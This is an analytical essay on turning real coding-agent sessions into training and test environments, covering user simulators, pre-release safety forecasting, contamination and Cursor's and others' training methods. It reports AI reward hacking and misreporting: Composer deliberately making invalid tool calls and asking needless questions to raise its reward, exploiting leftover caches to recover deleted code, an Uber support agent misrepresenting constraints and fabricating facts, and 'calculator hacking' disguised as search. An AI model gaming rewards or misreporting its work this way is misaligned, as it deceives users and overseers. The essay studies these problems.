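Opus 4.8 needed 1.38 corrections per task, and MiniMax-2.7 needed 2.17. Across the seven models, corrections per task and pass rate had a correlation of −0.92. The pattern is plausible, but seven models is a small sample, and the two measures aren't independent, because an agent that does the task wrong gives the simulated user more to correct.

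In one of two checks of the simulator's faithfulness, the team split each original session into separate requests and measured how fully the simulated user repeated them and whether it stayed within their scope. The combined score was between 0.68 and 0.72 for every model. These similar scores make the comparison between models fairer, but the simulated user left out roughly a quarter of the original requests, by weight. Some omissions may be correct, since the user doesn't need to ask for something the agent has already done.

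For the other check, four people looked at pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and judged which was real. They picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgments, close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing. The simulated user therefore passes for a person, but this doesn't show that it reacts to a new agent as the real user would have.

### Inferring why the user spoke

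*SWE-WhatIf* tries to model the user's reasons. A group of language-model agents reads the recording and extracts the user's *intents* (the outcomes or information the user wanted), the *criteria* for satisfying each one, and the *conditions* that led the user to raise or drop it. For the online shop, an intent might be to get a complete nightly export, and the criterion might be that the export includes the orders after the first 100.

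During the replay, each intent is *blocked* until its conditions hold, then *open* until the simulated user mentions it, then *raised*. It becomes *dropped* if it no longer applies, or *abandoned* if the agent stops making progress. After each turn, the simulator checks the agent's work against the criteria, updates each intent's state and writes a reply in the recorded user's style. If the agent stopped at order 200, the simulated user could point this out, although the real user never did.

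The method assumes that users accepted whatever they didn't object to. If the recorded agent had scrambled the columns in an export and the user said nothing, the method would count that as approval, even if an accountant found the error days later.

The tests used 89 recorded sessions, 65 of them from *SWE-Together*. In one test, the simulators wrote the next reply at each point in a recording, and a judge model rated its similarity to the real reply from 0 to 100. Another test repeated this on reworded versions of the sessions. The last test measured how well the simulators adapted to an agent's behavior. For each session, one agent was told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and another was told to avoid them. A faithful simulator should be easier on the second agent, so the test counted how often that agent did better, adjusting for the number of user messages.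 A simulator that reacts the same way to both agents would score about 50%.

| Test | *SWE-Together* simulator | *SWE-WhatIf* simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to the real user's next reply | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| Similarity over three replies in a row | 40.4 | 44.9 |
| Average similarity on reworded sessions | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Win rate of the agent that avoids the known mistakes | 55.6% | 66.3% |
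| Replays where the simulated user let the agent continue although the real user stepped in | 96.1% | 5.6% |
| Replays with requests for extra work that the real user never asked for | 44.9% | 52.2% |
| Replays with a request made earlier than the real user made it | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| Replays that left out a request that still applied | 35.4% | 21.3% |

The similarity scores are nearly equal, and both are low. No test measured how similar a real user's replies would be if they answered the same agent twice, so it isn't clear how far 53 is from the best possible score.

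*SWE-Together*'s simulator is mostly too passive, while *SWE-WhatIf*'s is more likely to ask for things too early. When the new agent left the recorded path, *SWE-Together*'s simulator often had no message that fitted and told the agent to carry on. Passivity is probably the worse fault when testing whether a new model behaves better than an old one, because a simulated user that accepts everything won't reveal the difference. The adaptation result also favors *SWE-WhatIf*, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. *SWE-WhatIf*'s win rate is significantly above 50% and *SWE-Together*'s is not, but if both results vary about equally, the 10.7-point difference between them has a standard error of about 6 points.

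*SWE-WhatIf* then ranked five newer models on 58 of the tasks. Its ranking agreed with Agent Arena's, which is based on real users' sessions, on nine of the ten pairs of models. *SWE-Together*'s published ranking agreed on eight, so *SWE-WhatIf*'s advantage is a single pair.

The most direct evidence that the simulated replies are faithful to real users comes from 16 people who supplied their own sessions and read replays of up to three turns. They marked 49% of their simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Some found the replies too formal, or too insistent on a point they would have let go.

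### Forecasting a release from past conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations from the current model's users, delete everything after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Because the test stops after one reply, OpenAI doesn't need to simulate the user. Grader models then count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tools or producing disallowed sexual content. These rates are forecasts of how often the model will misbehave in deployment, which OpenAI can check after release.

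OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and Codex. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

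OpenAI's existing tests use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases where the rate of misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the new method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the existing tests in 7. But the new method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. They were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, and for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, though a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

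The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated setting, which accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

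This is fairly good news for the batch loop. For chat, the previous model's conversations seem to be a reasonable substitute for the next model's, at least when releases are months apart. An inaccurate environment does more damage than slightly old requests. The result may not hold for a release that changes what people ask for.

Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

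Simulating an agent's session requires tool responses as well as a conversation, so Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model compared real and simulated continuations and picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator gained access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, that rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

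Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. OpenAI notes that people who volunteered their chats may have left out sensitive uses, and that the way people use AI has changed since then. Even with private data, OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages.

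### Keeping test tasks out of training

A developer who rebuilds a session as an environment can use it for training or testing, but not both. Training can teach a model tricks that work only on that repository or verifier, so passing the same task later is weak evidence that it can solve new ones. Suppose a model solves 60% of unfamiliar tasks, and 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks were in its training set. If it solves 19 of those 20, it scores 67%. The seven-point increase is larger than the gap between first and second place on *SWE-Together*.

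Training and test data can overlap even when they come from different sessions. If Monday's session at the online shop becomes a test and Tuesday's becomes a training environment, the files in Tuesday's environment already contain the loop that fixes Monday's bug. Separating whole projects or customers is safer. OpenAI did this when it tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had none in the training data. A developer can also train on sessions before a certain date and test on later ones, to check whether the model still performs well as users' requests change.

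Cursor argues that CursorBench avoids contamination because its tasks come from private sessions instead of public repositories. This is a good argument when the benchmark is used to test other companies' models, but for Cursor's own model, Composer, it holds only if Cursor keeps those sessions, and closely related ones, out of its training data.

Benchmarks made from public sessions are more exposed to training-data contamination. *SWE-Together* favors public repositories, so the real fix may be in a project's history, where later models can train on it. The session recordings may also end up in training sets. An earlier description of the DataClaw tool, *Export your Claude Code conversations to Hugging Face as structured training data*, invites people to publish their sessions to "help make future models better".

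New sessions can replace the leaked ones, but usable sessions are scarce. At *SWE-Together*'s rate of converting *SWE-chat* sessions into tasks, the full collection of almost 18,000 sessions would yield about 150 tasks. If each model tries each task once, a score of 60% on 109 tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so a developer who removes many tasks from the test set can no longer compare similar models. Retired test tasks can be used for training once a new version of the test is ready, but they can't return to the test afterward, because later models built from the trained weights may retain the effects of that training.

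## What developers report about mining their own products for training tasks

Companies that sell AI coding tools see far more real sessions than the public collections contain, and several have described how they train their models. They give a lot of detail about harnesses, rewards and machines but much less about where their training tasks come from, so it is easy to assume more than they have stated.

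### Composer 2 and its practice machines

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. It first continued the model's pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code. Then it ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose mix, in Cursor's words, "reflects the most common use cases". This suggests that Cursor matched the proportions of tasks to what its users ask for. In describing the reinforcement learning, Cursor doesn't say whether any task began as a user's session.

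In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said that Cursor buys nothing from companies that sell training environments, because GitHub already offers a very large number of them. A model can turn a repository into a working environment by installing everything the code needs. Tasks that need other services are harder to set up, such as testing a change to a database's structure, which requires a running database. Cursor's users may determine the mix of tasks while public repositories supply the code, though Cassano didn't say so. He declined to describe the reward.

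Cursor runs a fixed number of rollouts on each task, updates the model, and never trains on that prompt again. This prevents the model from memorising an answer over repeated visits, but it uses up tasks quickly. Cursor judges how hard a task is by how many turns and thinking tokens its rollouts took, and gives harder tasks a larger share later in the run. These measures require no extra work to collect, but a missing dependency can also make a rollout long, so the rule could favor some broken environments along with the hard tasks.

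Cursor also skips GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so that trivial differences in score stay small. If ten attempts all succeed, but five score 1.00 and five score 0.99 because they were slightly long-winded, the division would turn these scores into +1 and −1, the same as if five attempts had succeeded and five had failed.

Besides correctness, Cursor rewards coding style and communication, and it penalises habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. During training, its researchers saw the model start leaving long reasoning in code comments, or using the terminal instead of its other tools. They add new rewards when such habits appear. This works like a very short batch loop, except that the failures come from training rollouts, so users never encounter them.

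A further penalty discourages wasted effort:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x is a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. The penalty for one more unit of effort is about (1 + kx)^(−q), so an extra step is penalized more in a quick edit than in a long investigation. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen for illustration, the penalty per extra unit falls from 1 at the start of a task to 0.1 when x reaches 99.

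When a session exceeds the model's context window, the model summarizes it and continues from the summary. The final reward also applies to the summaries, so the model learns to write ones that help it finish the task.

Cursor runs each rollout in its own small virtual machine with a full set of development tools, including a browser. These machines run on Anyrun, the platform that also runs cloud agents for Cursor's customers. One cluster can start more than 500 machines per second and manage hundreds of thousands. A proxy controls their internet access. Some tools, such as semantic search, depend on Cursor's servers, so the company keeps a separate copy of its production backend for training.

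Anyrun can also copy a machine, including its memory, in the middle of a task. Cursor uses these copies to recover from crashes and to inspect finished rollouts. They could also serve as mid-task starting points, which should reduce the number of deployments a long task requires.

Cursor copies its product so closely because, according to Cassano, the model can sometimes detect a fake environment and then tries tricks to earn more reward. In some environments, though, Cursor deliberately checks tool arguments more strictly than the product does or removes a tool.

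### Composer 2.5 and feedback at the point of the mistake

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a new way to correct small mistakes in long rollouts. If a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of good calls, the mistake barely affects its final reward. Cursor therefore gives feedback at the point of the mistake:

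1. Pick the message in which the model could have done better.
2. Insert a short hint into the context at that point, such as a list of the available tools.
3. Compute the probabilities the model gives to each next token when it can see the hint.
4. Train the model without the hint towards those probabilities, for that message only.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of calling the missing tool without the hint and a 2% chance with the hint. The update lowers the first probability towards the second, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole rollout.

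This resembles DAgger, because the learner gets into trouble through its own actions and a better-informed teacher shows it what to do next. The teacher is the same model with a hint, so Cursor doesn't need a human expert, but the method can teach only what the model can already do when reminded. Someone or something must also find the mistake and write the hint, and Cursor doesn't explain how it does either. A user's complaint could supply a hint, such as "check whether there are more than 100 orders" in the online-shop session, but Cursor's example comes from a training rollout.

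The other large change was to the training tasks. Composer began to solve most of them as it improved, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one method, *feature deletion*, an agent receives a codebase with a large set of tests and removes a feature without breaking the rest of the program. The new task is to rebuild the feature, and the feature's tests serve as the verifier.

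Feature deletion doesn't require traces or users. Cursor has plenty of both, so its decision to expand synthetic tasks may mean that it is shorter on hard problems with reliable verifiers than on user requests. However, deleted code leaves remnants that a model can exploit. In one task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover type-checking cache and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring.

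### Trillions of tokens from Cursor's users

Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed its acquisition of the company. Cursor had already trained a model with SpaceX's AI division. *Introducing Grok 4.5* contains Cursor's clearest statement about user data: "Training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data". The data covers how users interact with codebases and tools, including how developers and agents work together. If sessions average 100,000 tokens, each trillion tokens would represent ten million sessions, about 28 times as many as Wu and colleagues started with for Terminal-Universe.

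That statement concerns the data the model learned from. Cursor describes its reinforcement-learning environments separately. Engineers specify a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then build, test and refine the environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would otherwise have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. SpaceXAI puts the number of reinforcement-learning tasks in the hundreds of thousands, according to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5*. Cursor doesn't connect the user data to the environments, though an engineer may well choose a problem because users keep running into it.

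Some outside accounts claim more than Cursor does. *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 Undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI on Coding Agent Pricing* describes a data set that "leaned heavily" on Cursor's usage patterns, but Cursor wrote only that training "included" this data. Without a total, outsiders cannot calculate its share. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* is more careful, listing Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. In the Sequoia Capital interview, the host suggested that Cursor could train Composer 2 at almost pretraining scale because so much code passes through its product. Cassano answered "Yeah" without elaborating, which is weak evidence that customers' code went into the model.

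For the next model, Cursor had Grok 4.5 produce new demonstrations for SFT and filtered out the bad ones with model-based checks. This fits the Terminal-Universe result, in which training on a stronger model's new solutions worked far better than training on the original traces. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* also lists the kinds of reinforcement-learning tasks, from knowledge work to computer-aided design, but doesn't give their sources.

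These gaps don't prove that Cursor left user sessions out of its training tasks, because it may not have reported where every task came from. Its first announcement of Composer 2 didn't mention the base model, Kimi K2.5, and co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

### SWE-check and reward linearization

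Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, has explained more fully how feedback from use changed a model. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that reads a programmer's latest changes and lists the bugs they probably introduced. Cognition trained it with Applied Compute, a company that trains specialised models.

The training tasks come from the histories of code repositories. For each task, the builders link a bug fix to the change that caused the bug. The model starts with the code as it stood after that change and has to find the bug. Feng and colleagues' published example comes from goose, a project on GitHub. The program held a lock while waiting for another step that might need the same lock, so it could hang forever.

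Cognition's staff tried early versions of the model in their own work and complained that it reported bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a definition. The model had no quick way to do this, so the team added lookup tools to both Windsurf and the training environment and then retrained it. The team also adjusted the mix of bug types and programming languages in the training tasks to match what it expected in production.

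The reward changed because early versions raised too many false alarms. *Precision*, P, is the share of reported bugs that are real, and *recall*, R, is the share of real bugs that the model reports. The F-score combines them:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, the two count equally. Feng and colleagues switched to β = 0.5, which favors precision.

They wanted to raise the F-score calculated from average precision and average recall across many code changes, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each rollout. Giving each rollout its own F-score doesn't work, because the average of those scores differs from the F-score calculated from average precision and recall. For example, with β = 0.5, a rollout with precision 1 and recall 0.2 has an F-score of about 0.56, and one with precision 0.2 and recall 1 has an F-score of about 0.24. These scores average 0.40, but the rollouts'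 average precision and recall are both 0.6, which gives an F-score of 0.60.

*Reward linearization* replaces the curved formula with a straight-line approximation near the model's starting point:

change in F ≈ a × (change in P) + b × (change in R)

a = (1 + β²)R² / (β²P + R)²

b = (1 + β²)β²P² / (β²P + R)²

The weights a and b are calculated from average precision (P) and average recall (R) before training. The average of aP + bR over many rollouts equals a times average precision plus b times average recall, so each rollout can be scored separately and training still pushes the overall result in the right direction. After rescaling, the reward was ½P + R.

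Recall counts double, despite the decision to favor precision, because the weights depend on the model's starting precision and recall. The ratio of the precision weight to the recall weight is a/b = R²/(β²P²). If β is 0.5 and a is half of b, recall must have started at about 35% of precision, for instance 0.21 against 0.6. A model that misses most bugs raises its F-score fastest by finding more of them. If recall rose to 0.6 while precision stayed the same, the correct weights would favor precision by four to one. Feng and colleagues kept the weights fixed because the slopes didn't change drastically during their runs, but a run with larger gains would need new weights partway through.

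The scoring rules also discourage false alarms. If a code change has no bugs and the model reports none, precision and recall both count as 1, so the reward is 1.5. If the model reports a bug in clean code, both count as 0, and it loses the full 1.5.

The team then trained the model to be fast, in a second, much shorter phase. It had recorded how long colleagues waited before switching away from an early version, and it penalized each rollout according to the share who would have left by the time it finished. If 30% had switched away by a certain time, a rollout estimated to take that long would receive roughly 30% of the maximum penalty. The team kept the phases separate because training for accuracy and speed together from the start produced a model that answered quickly but missed real bugs.

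On held-out tasks from the same pipeline, training closed a gap of 0.09 in F1 score between the model and Claude Opus 4.6. On bugs from Cognition's own code, the gap fell from 0.49 to 0.29. The second test is closer to real use, and the large remaining gap suggests that the training tasks didn't match it well. Feng and colleagues trace every part of the training run to the production environment or "feedback from real users", but the users whose feedback they describe were their coworkers, and programmers outside an AI company might have different complaints.

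### Uber's support simulator and Meta's kernel search

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that Uber built for customer-support agents. The agent can look up customers, orders, past conversations and company policies. It can issue refunds, order replacements and lock accounts that look fraudulent. A program compares the result with a prepared correct answer. It ignores the order of the actions but counts repeats, so an agent that issues two refunds fails if the customer was due one.

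Arora and colleagues found that rewarding only the outcome taught the agent bad habits. In about 40% of the episodes that earned a positive reward, the agent misrepresented a constraint, and in about 3.8% of episodes it made something up. They don't give the number of episodes. To catch such behavior, they compare the number of records at the start and end of an episode, which shows whether the agent created any needlessly. They also compare the facts in its reply with what the tools returned. A separate score penalizes repeated calls, malformed requests and unnecessary steps.

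The paper calls the system "closed-loop" and uses "traces" to mean records of simulated runs. The system's tasks come from a curated suite, and Arora and colleagues don't mention customers' conversations as a source. They also don't report how any model performed after training in it. Uber has therefore described the components of a batch loop but hasn't shown one working.

The loop in Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) is more complete, partly because the problem suits it. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. A Meta engineer specifies the operation, the chip and a performance goal. KernelEvolve then writes candidate kernels, compares their output bit by bit with a reference version and measures their speed. It uses the results to write better ones, and may try hundreds before it stops.

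Each session logs the reasoning, code changes and measurements. Meta uses these logs to train smaller models by reinforcement learning, with measured kernel performance as the reward. It can skip the hardest stages of the batch loop because, unlike the tasks in the online shop's export, each task already has a starting state and a verifier and needs no reply from the person who set it.

Meta reports over 60% more inference throughput for an advertising model on Nvidia chips, and over 25% more training throughput for another on its own chips. It credits these gains to KernelEvolve as a whole and gives no results for the smaller models. The system also turns successful strategies into short pieces of advice that later sessions can read immediately, without any training. If later kernels improve, the advice may account for as much of the improvement as the training does, just as better prompts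 accounted for part of the gain in the TRACE experiments.

### What other model developers name as their sources

Among developers of general-purpose models, Xiaomi is fairly specific about its training tasks. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists about 120,000 for coding agents and 150,000 for search agents. The coding tasks come from real GitHub issues, and unit tests verify the solutions. For web development, Xiaomi starts with selected real web pages and invents a request that a user might have made, which is almost the reverse of mining a log of real requests.

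*Let It Flow* (2025) comes closer to the batch loop. The team behind its model, ROME, collected records of calls to software services and used them to ground the model's tool calls in working environments. The records came from internal development and testing, so they would contain mistakes engineers made while trying out a service, but few of the odd requests that customers make. The team also built a simulated shop for training from real product catalogues.

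OpenAI replays past conversations for testing, and Anthropic advises saving user-reported failures as tests, but neither practice shows that the same sessions became training environments. In 2022, OpenAI reported how many customer prompts it had used to train InstructGPT. A similar count for environments rebuilt from user sessions would settle much of the uncertainty.

### Why the gains are hard to attribute

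Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 47.3% for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness. The 14.4-point gain reflects the combined effect of extra pretraining, a short SFT phase and reinforcement learning, each of which used more compute. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2.

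Later releases changed several things at once as well.

| Model | Base | Main changes that Cursor announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5, as for Composer 2 | More training, targeted hints, 25 times as many synthetic tasks |
| Grok 4.5 | New, apparently trained from scratch | Trillions of tokens of Cursor data, broader subjects, agent-built environments |
| Grok 4.6 | Builds on Grok 4.5 | Longer supplemental training, regenerated demonstrations |
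| Grok 4.7 | Larger than Grok 4.6's | Longer training on harder tasks that take several hours |

The step from Composer 2 to 2.5 is the easiest to interpret because both used the same base model, but nobody outside Cursor can separate the effect of the hints from that of the tasks. The step to Grok 4.5, the one for which Cursor announced the user data, is the hardest to interpret because it also came with far more compute. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, Cursor's first model trained from scratch, apparently Grok 4.5, used ten to twenty times as much compute as its earlier ones.

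Private benchmarks make the results harder to assess. Cursor accidentally included an earlier copy of its codebase in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left the score out of the announcement and removed the copy from the training data for future models. It reports 48.6% for Grok 4.7, but on version 4.1 of the benchmark, so the score isn't comparable with Composer 2's.

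A fair test of tasks rebuilt from users' sessions would train one copy of a model on them and another copy on tasks from public repositories, with the same compute and number of tasks. Both copies would then be tested on later sessions from customers whose work appeared in neither set. Cursor has run a similar experiment on pretraining. It gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better also earned more reward. The results section for Composer 2 has no similar comparison of task mixes, although the same small model would have been enough to run one.

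## Speed and scale compared with online learning from live users

Cursor calls its live updating of Composer *real-time RL*. It can release a new version to users five hours after the last one, while Composer 2.5 came about two months after Composer 2. These intervals are hard to compare directly because the model learns far less in one five-hour cycle than in a full training run.

### What the live updates changed

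Each cycle draws on billions of tokens from users' sessions. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, among people who let Cursor choose the model. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, margins of error or number of updates for these figures. If 10% of answers had previously drawn a dissatisfied follow-up and the reported change is relative, the rate fell to about 9.7%, or three fewer complaints per 1,000 answers. Each arm of the test would need about 73,000 answers for a difference that small to be twice its standard error. If thirty updates had contributed equally, measuring the effect of one would take 900 times as many answers, or about 66 million. The test suites that Cursor runs before each deployment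 can therefore catch a version that has broken something, but they can't show that a single update helped. The drop in latency also makes the other two results harder to interpret, since people who wait less may complain less about the same answer.

Each cycle needs so much data partly because effects are small and partly because the data must come from the version being trained. A developer who reuses older sessions must weight each one by how much more or less likely the new version is to take the same actions. For a 50-step session, the weight is 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, if the new version is 2% more likely to take each action, and about 0.36 if it is 2% less likely. A few sessions soon dominate the estimate. Jackson and colleagues add that older data raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it still helps.

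The large batches also leave hardware idle, because the trainer has to wait for fresh sessions. Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that this is a main reason Cursor doesn't rely on live updates alone. In simulated training, rollouts and updates run at the same time, and the team accepts that some rollouts come from a version of the model that is a few steps old.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

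One of the two ways Composer found to raise its live reward without doing better work was to make invalid tool calls on purpose. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at the task. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0. A model with a success chance of q then expects 2q − 1 from trying, so it earns more by making an invalid call whenever q is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

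The second trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Some questions are welcome, but the reward did not penalize asking too many, so the editing rate fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

This behavior can also inflate a metric like the one in the A/B test. Suppose 80 of 100 requests lead to safe edits and 20 lead to risky ones, and that 90% of the safe edits and half of the risky edits persist. Overall, 82% of edits persist. If the model asks a question instead of making the 20 risky edits, the figure rises to 90%, even though the model does less of the work.

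Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use. In simulation a cheat just earns a higher score, but real users complain, which makes each attempt a kind of bug report. This is true of cheats that users can see. But both of Composer's tricks exploited the rules that turn reactions into rewards, so an annoyed user couldn't lower a score that Cursor's software had discarded.

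### Learning every night from users' reactions

Cursor's test relies on one company's figures and an unstated number of updates. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed the same kind of loop for much longer, with simulated users and small models of 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and overnight trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The training combined SFT with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse attempts, so it wasn't reinforcement learning in the sense used for Composer. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", some a year long, on simulated online shopping and on τ²-Bench.

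The choice of judge mattered most. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp then trained a separate, frozen model to read the user's next message and decide whether the attempt had succeeded. One version mistook polite messages such as "thanks for trying" for approval, and three of its five lives collapsed after the first night's training. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five lives stayed close to the results obtained with a judge that knew the true outcome. They then declined, although their lessons were still clean, and by day 60 they were no better than models that judged themselves. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of lessons.

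On τ²-Bench, the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database, so it can thank the agent for a task that failed. The reader interpreted these customers correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted came from such failures. Across 97 two-week shopping lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final results (rank correlation −0.81).

Even a reader that rarely errs can let in a large share of failures if the model is weak. Kongsilp's second version misread about 3% of negative reactions as positive on held-out data. Suppose a model succeeds at 5 of its 30 tasks a night and the reader accepts 3 of the successes. At that error rate, the 25 failures add an average of 0.75 bad lessons, a fifth of all the lessons accepted. If the model succeeds at 25 tasks and the reader accepts 15, the 5 failures add 0.15, or about 1%. So a stronger model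 gets cleaner lessons from the same users. Cassano gave a simpler reason why live training can't build a model from scratch. People won't use a bad model, so they won't give it any feedback.

Some newer methods try to learn more than a yes or no from each reaction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a form of self-teaching that needs no reward model or preference labels. It compares the model's original answer with what the model would have done had it already seen the user's next message, then trains the model towards the latter. The user's message serves as a hint, much like the targeted hints in Composer 2.5, which users don't write. In the online-shop session, a model that can see the complaint about the first 100 orders is more likely to look for a second page, and training would carry some of that over to sessions without the complaint. But *Different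 Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message can imply several changes that suit different situations, or no lasting change at all. For example, a user who writes "just fix it" may only be in a hurry that day.

### Adding up the time and the training signal

The time from a failure to its fix is the sum of the stages in between:

batch cycle = collect + filter + rebuild + write verifier + check + train + evaluate + release

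online cycle = collect reactions + update weights + test + deploy

If the batch loop spends 14 days on collection, 14 on filtering and building, 21 on training and 11 on evaluation and release, it takes 60 days. That is about the gap between Composer 2 and 2.5, although Cursor hasn't published its real schedule. A five-hour online cycle could run 288 times in 60 days.

Under these assumptions, the newest trace used for a batch release is 46 days old on release day and 106 days old just before the next release. If the online cycle spends its first two hours collecting, its newest session is three to eight hours old. Overlapping the batch stages would allow more frequent releases, but the newest trace would still be 46 days old on release day.

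The difference in speed matters when conditions change after deployment. Suppose the product handles 240,000 sessions a day, and a new library version makes 1% of them fail, starting just after the batch loop has finished collecting data. The batch loop fixes the problem 106 days later, after about 254,000 failed sessions. An online loop that needs ten cycles to learn the change fixes it after about 5,000. A developer wouldn't wait 106 days, though, because adding a line to the agent's instructions could fix much of the problem the same afternoon.

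Comparing 288 updates with one also exaggerates the difference. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which ran the infrastructure for Composer's training, told Sequoia Capital that each training step in a simulated run takes five to fifteen minutes. At ten minutes a step, 21 days of training contains about 3,000 steps, compared with 288 if each live cycle makes one large update. The batch loop revises the model more often, but users see only the last revision. When users' needs stay the same, training in a few large batches loses little compared with constant updating.

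The training signal needs a separate count:

batch signal = traces × yield × rollouts per environment

online signal = interactions × 1

The yield is the share of traces that become working environments. Dzhulgakov said that developers run 16 to 128 simulated rollouts from the same prompt. The table assumes that each cycle collects five billion tokens at an average of 100,000 per session, which gives 50,000 sessions. For the batch loop, it uses the strict ratio of one test task per 155 traces from *Trace2Eval* and assumes 64 rollouts per task. It also assumes that every user reacts, which favors the online loop.

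| Over 60 days | Online loop | Batch loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logged sessions | 14.4 million | 14.4 million |
| Tasks obtained | 14.4 million | 93,000 |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 64 |
| Scored attempts | 14.4 million | 5.9 million |
| Worth in fully checked attempts | 0.8 million | 5.9 million |
| Versions that reach users | 288 | 1 |

The fifth row allows for the fact that a live reaction is less informative than a good verifier's score. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with 10%. With many attempts at one request, the developer can compare each score with that request's own average, and the variance around it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With one attempt per request, the developer has only the overall average of 0.5, and the variance is 0.25. The same precision then takes 2.8 times as many attempts. (A model that predicts how hard each request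 is would recover part of this.)

Suppose also that a user's reaction matches the true outcome 70% of the time. Success then raises the chance of a good reaction from 30% to 70%. That difference is 0.4, compared with 1 if reactions were always right, so the developer needs 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many reactions. Multiplying the two factors gives about 17 live reactions for each checked rollout. On these figures, the batch loop matches the online loop's signal if one trace in 1,100 becomes an environment. If reactions are right 90% of the time, one trace in 280 must become an environment.

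The estimate is rough, and it favors the batch loop. Sixty-four attempts at one task provide less varied training data than requests from 64 different users. The calculation also assumes the verifier is always right, but a verifier that wrongly ignores column order makes the same error in every rollout, and adding rollouts won't correct it. The batch loop also has to generate tokens solely for training. At 100,000 tokens each, its 5.9 million rollouts use 590 billion tokens, while the online loop's 1.4 trillion tokens are a by-product of serving customers.

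### Who bears the failures, and what lasts

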